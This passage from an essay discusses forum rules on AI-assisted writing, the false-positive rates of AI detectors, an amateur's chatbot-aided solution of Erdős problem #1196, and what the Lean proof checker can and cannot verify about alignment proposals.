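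The case for judging content alone is that AI can mislead people before they start writing. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy pointed out that a person can follow a chatbot's mistaken reasoning, put it in their own words and get no label, while someone who checks every step and uses AI over many drafts to find the clearest wording can get one. Another commenter replied that votes could sort good arguments from bad but couldn't show readers whose words they were reading, and that readers had a right to know.

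It was hard to define what counted as AI writing. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. By his reading, the new rule would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as AI writing. The moderators told him that the posts were fine and that the detector had scored them all zero. Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, added that he didn't trust authors in general to judge whether an AI's text still expressed their views, because even experienced members got this wrong.

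Nanda's scores suggest that the detector measures style, which is only loosely related to testimony. A newcomer who worked exactly as he does might read the rule, conclude that the method was forbidden, and lack the reputation to support a request for an exception.

Detectors also wrongly flag text that people wrote. How much this matters depends on who is posting. Suppose a detector catches 96 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text. Suppose AI wrote 75 percent of the posts by new users and 5 percent of those by established members.

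| | 1,000 posts by new users | 1,000 posts by established members |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts flagged | 720 | 48 |
| Human posts flagged | 5 | 19 |
| Human share of flagged posts | 0.7% | 28% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but more than a quarter of the established members it flags would be wrongly flagged. These rates are invented, but they show why extending automatic rejection to everyone is riskier than it looks, and why a label the author can dispute is a gentler way to use the detector.

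People who write in a second language have the most to lose. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advised them to let a chatbot fix only obvious typos, since readers had become more suspicious of chatbot style than of broken English. The EA Forum recommends asking an AI to correct grammar and accepts a full AI redraft if the author discloses it. But the forum may now also label such a redraft automatically, and some readers skip labeled posts. On LessWrong, the redraft would have to go in a block. One member who relied on Claude to turn thoughts into "normal speak" left two comments under the same post. The one written with Claude's help got 13 upvotes, and the one written alone got 1.

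The testimony argument is stronger for conceptual alignment work than elsewhere. Readers can check a proof or an experiment and ignore where the proposal came from, but when a proposal has neither, one of the few things they can do is question the author, which only works if the author understands the argument. This is a reason to ask newcomers to explain their ideas in their own words, even in bad English, but not a reason to reject an idea because a chatbot helped to find it.

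### An amateur and Erdős problem #1196

Chatbots have also helped people with no training make discoveries. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old who had never been to university, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he used a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history. He thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematics undergraduate who had worked with him on other Erdős problems. Barreto saw that the answer was special and told the experts.

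The problem is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Erdős gave each set *A* a score,

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

which is about 1.64 for the primes. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is large, the score can't be much above 1. The best earlier result had a limit of about 1.4.

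*Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea in the AI's answer into a general method. The method starts with a number *n* and divides it by a random prime-power factor, choosing each power of a prime *p* with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, this leads to 6 or 3 with probability 28 percent each (dividing by 2 or 4), and to 4 with probability 44 percent (dividing by 3). Repeating the step gives a path on which every number divides the one before it. A primitive set can therefore contain at most one number on the path, so the probabilities that its members are on the path add up to at most 1.

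Now suppose a random path of this kind passes through each large number *a* with probability at least 1/(*a* log *a*) divided by some constant *M*. Then

$$\frac{f(A)}{M} \le \sum_{a \in A} P(\text{the path passes through } a) \le 1$$

and so *f*(*A*) is at most *M*. With a suitable choice of starting points and a small change to the steps, *M* gets as close to 1 as anyone likes when the numbers are large enough, which proves the conjecture. The same method settled a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised version of another that mathematicians had seen as central to the subject.

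Price and Brooks were both amateurs who got a surprising answer from ChatGPT. But Price had started from a question that specialists had already stated exactly, and he soon showed the answer to someone who could judge it. Jared Duker Lichtman, the Stanford mathematician who had proved the earlier limit, called ChatGPT's raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to find out what it meant. Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao are among the paper's eight authors.

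Price's case isn't unique, so moderators can no longer assume that a proof an amateur produced with a chatbot must be wrong. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) reports that Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, wanted to test such claims and ended up solving Erdős problem #659 with Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had been verified by the next morning.

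### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians increasingly settle such questions with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier theorems. The company Math, Inc. translated a version of the proof of problem #1196 into Lean. In May 2026 Castelvecchi called this rare, because Lean still covered a limited range of mathematics. Machine-checked proofs have since become common for major AI results.

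A newcomer can use Lean too, or ask a chatbot to. Here is the main step of the invented proposal about mutual benefit, with `h` for the benefit to humans now, `h'` for the benefit after harming them, and `a` for the benefit to the AI:

```
theorem harming_humans_never_pays (h h' a : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (harm : h' < h) : h' * a < h * a :=
  mul_lt_mul_of_pos_right harm ha
```

The proof correctly shows that if one number is smaller than another, it stays smaller when you multiply both by the same positive number. The theorem's name doesn't affect the check, so Lean would accept the same proof under the name `harming_humans_always_pays`. Nothing in the code connects `h` to people. The proof also assumes that `a` is the same before and after the harm, and that assumption made the original argument fail. Lean helps by forcing the author to write the assumption down, but someone still has to notice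 that it is unrealistic.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If an author assumes both that people can always change what an AI does and that nobody can ever change what it does, Lean will accept a proof that the AI is safe and also a proof that it is dangerous.

Lean can therefore do most of the third check, whether the conclusion follows. It requires the author to state definitions and assumptions in full, but it doesn't check whether they are the right ones. Alexander Turner's theorem about power-seeking would pass, for example, even though Turner considers it practically irrelevant to alignment.

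In number theory this gap is small. Erdős and his colleagues wrote down problem #1196 sixty years before anyone solved it, and specialists agree on what a primitive set is, so they can compare the Lean statement with the original. A chatbot-written alignment framework usually has no earlier statement to compare with, because the same conversation produced the definitions, the theorem and the proof. If such a framework comes with a Lean certificate, a reader with limited time is better off checking the definitions than the proof.
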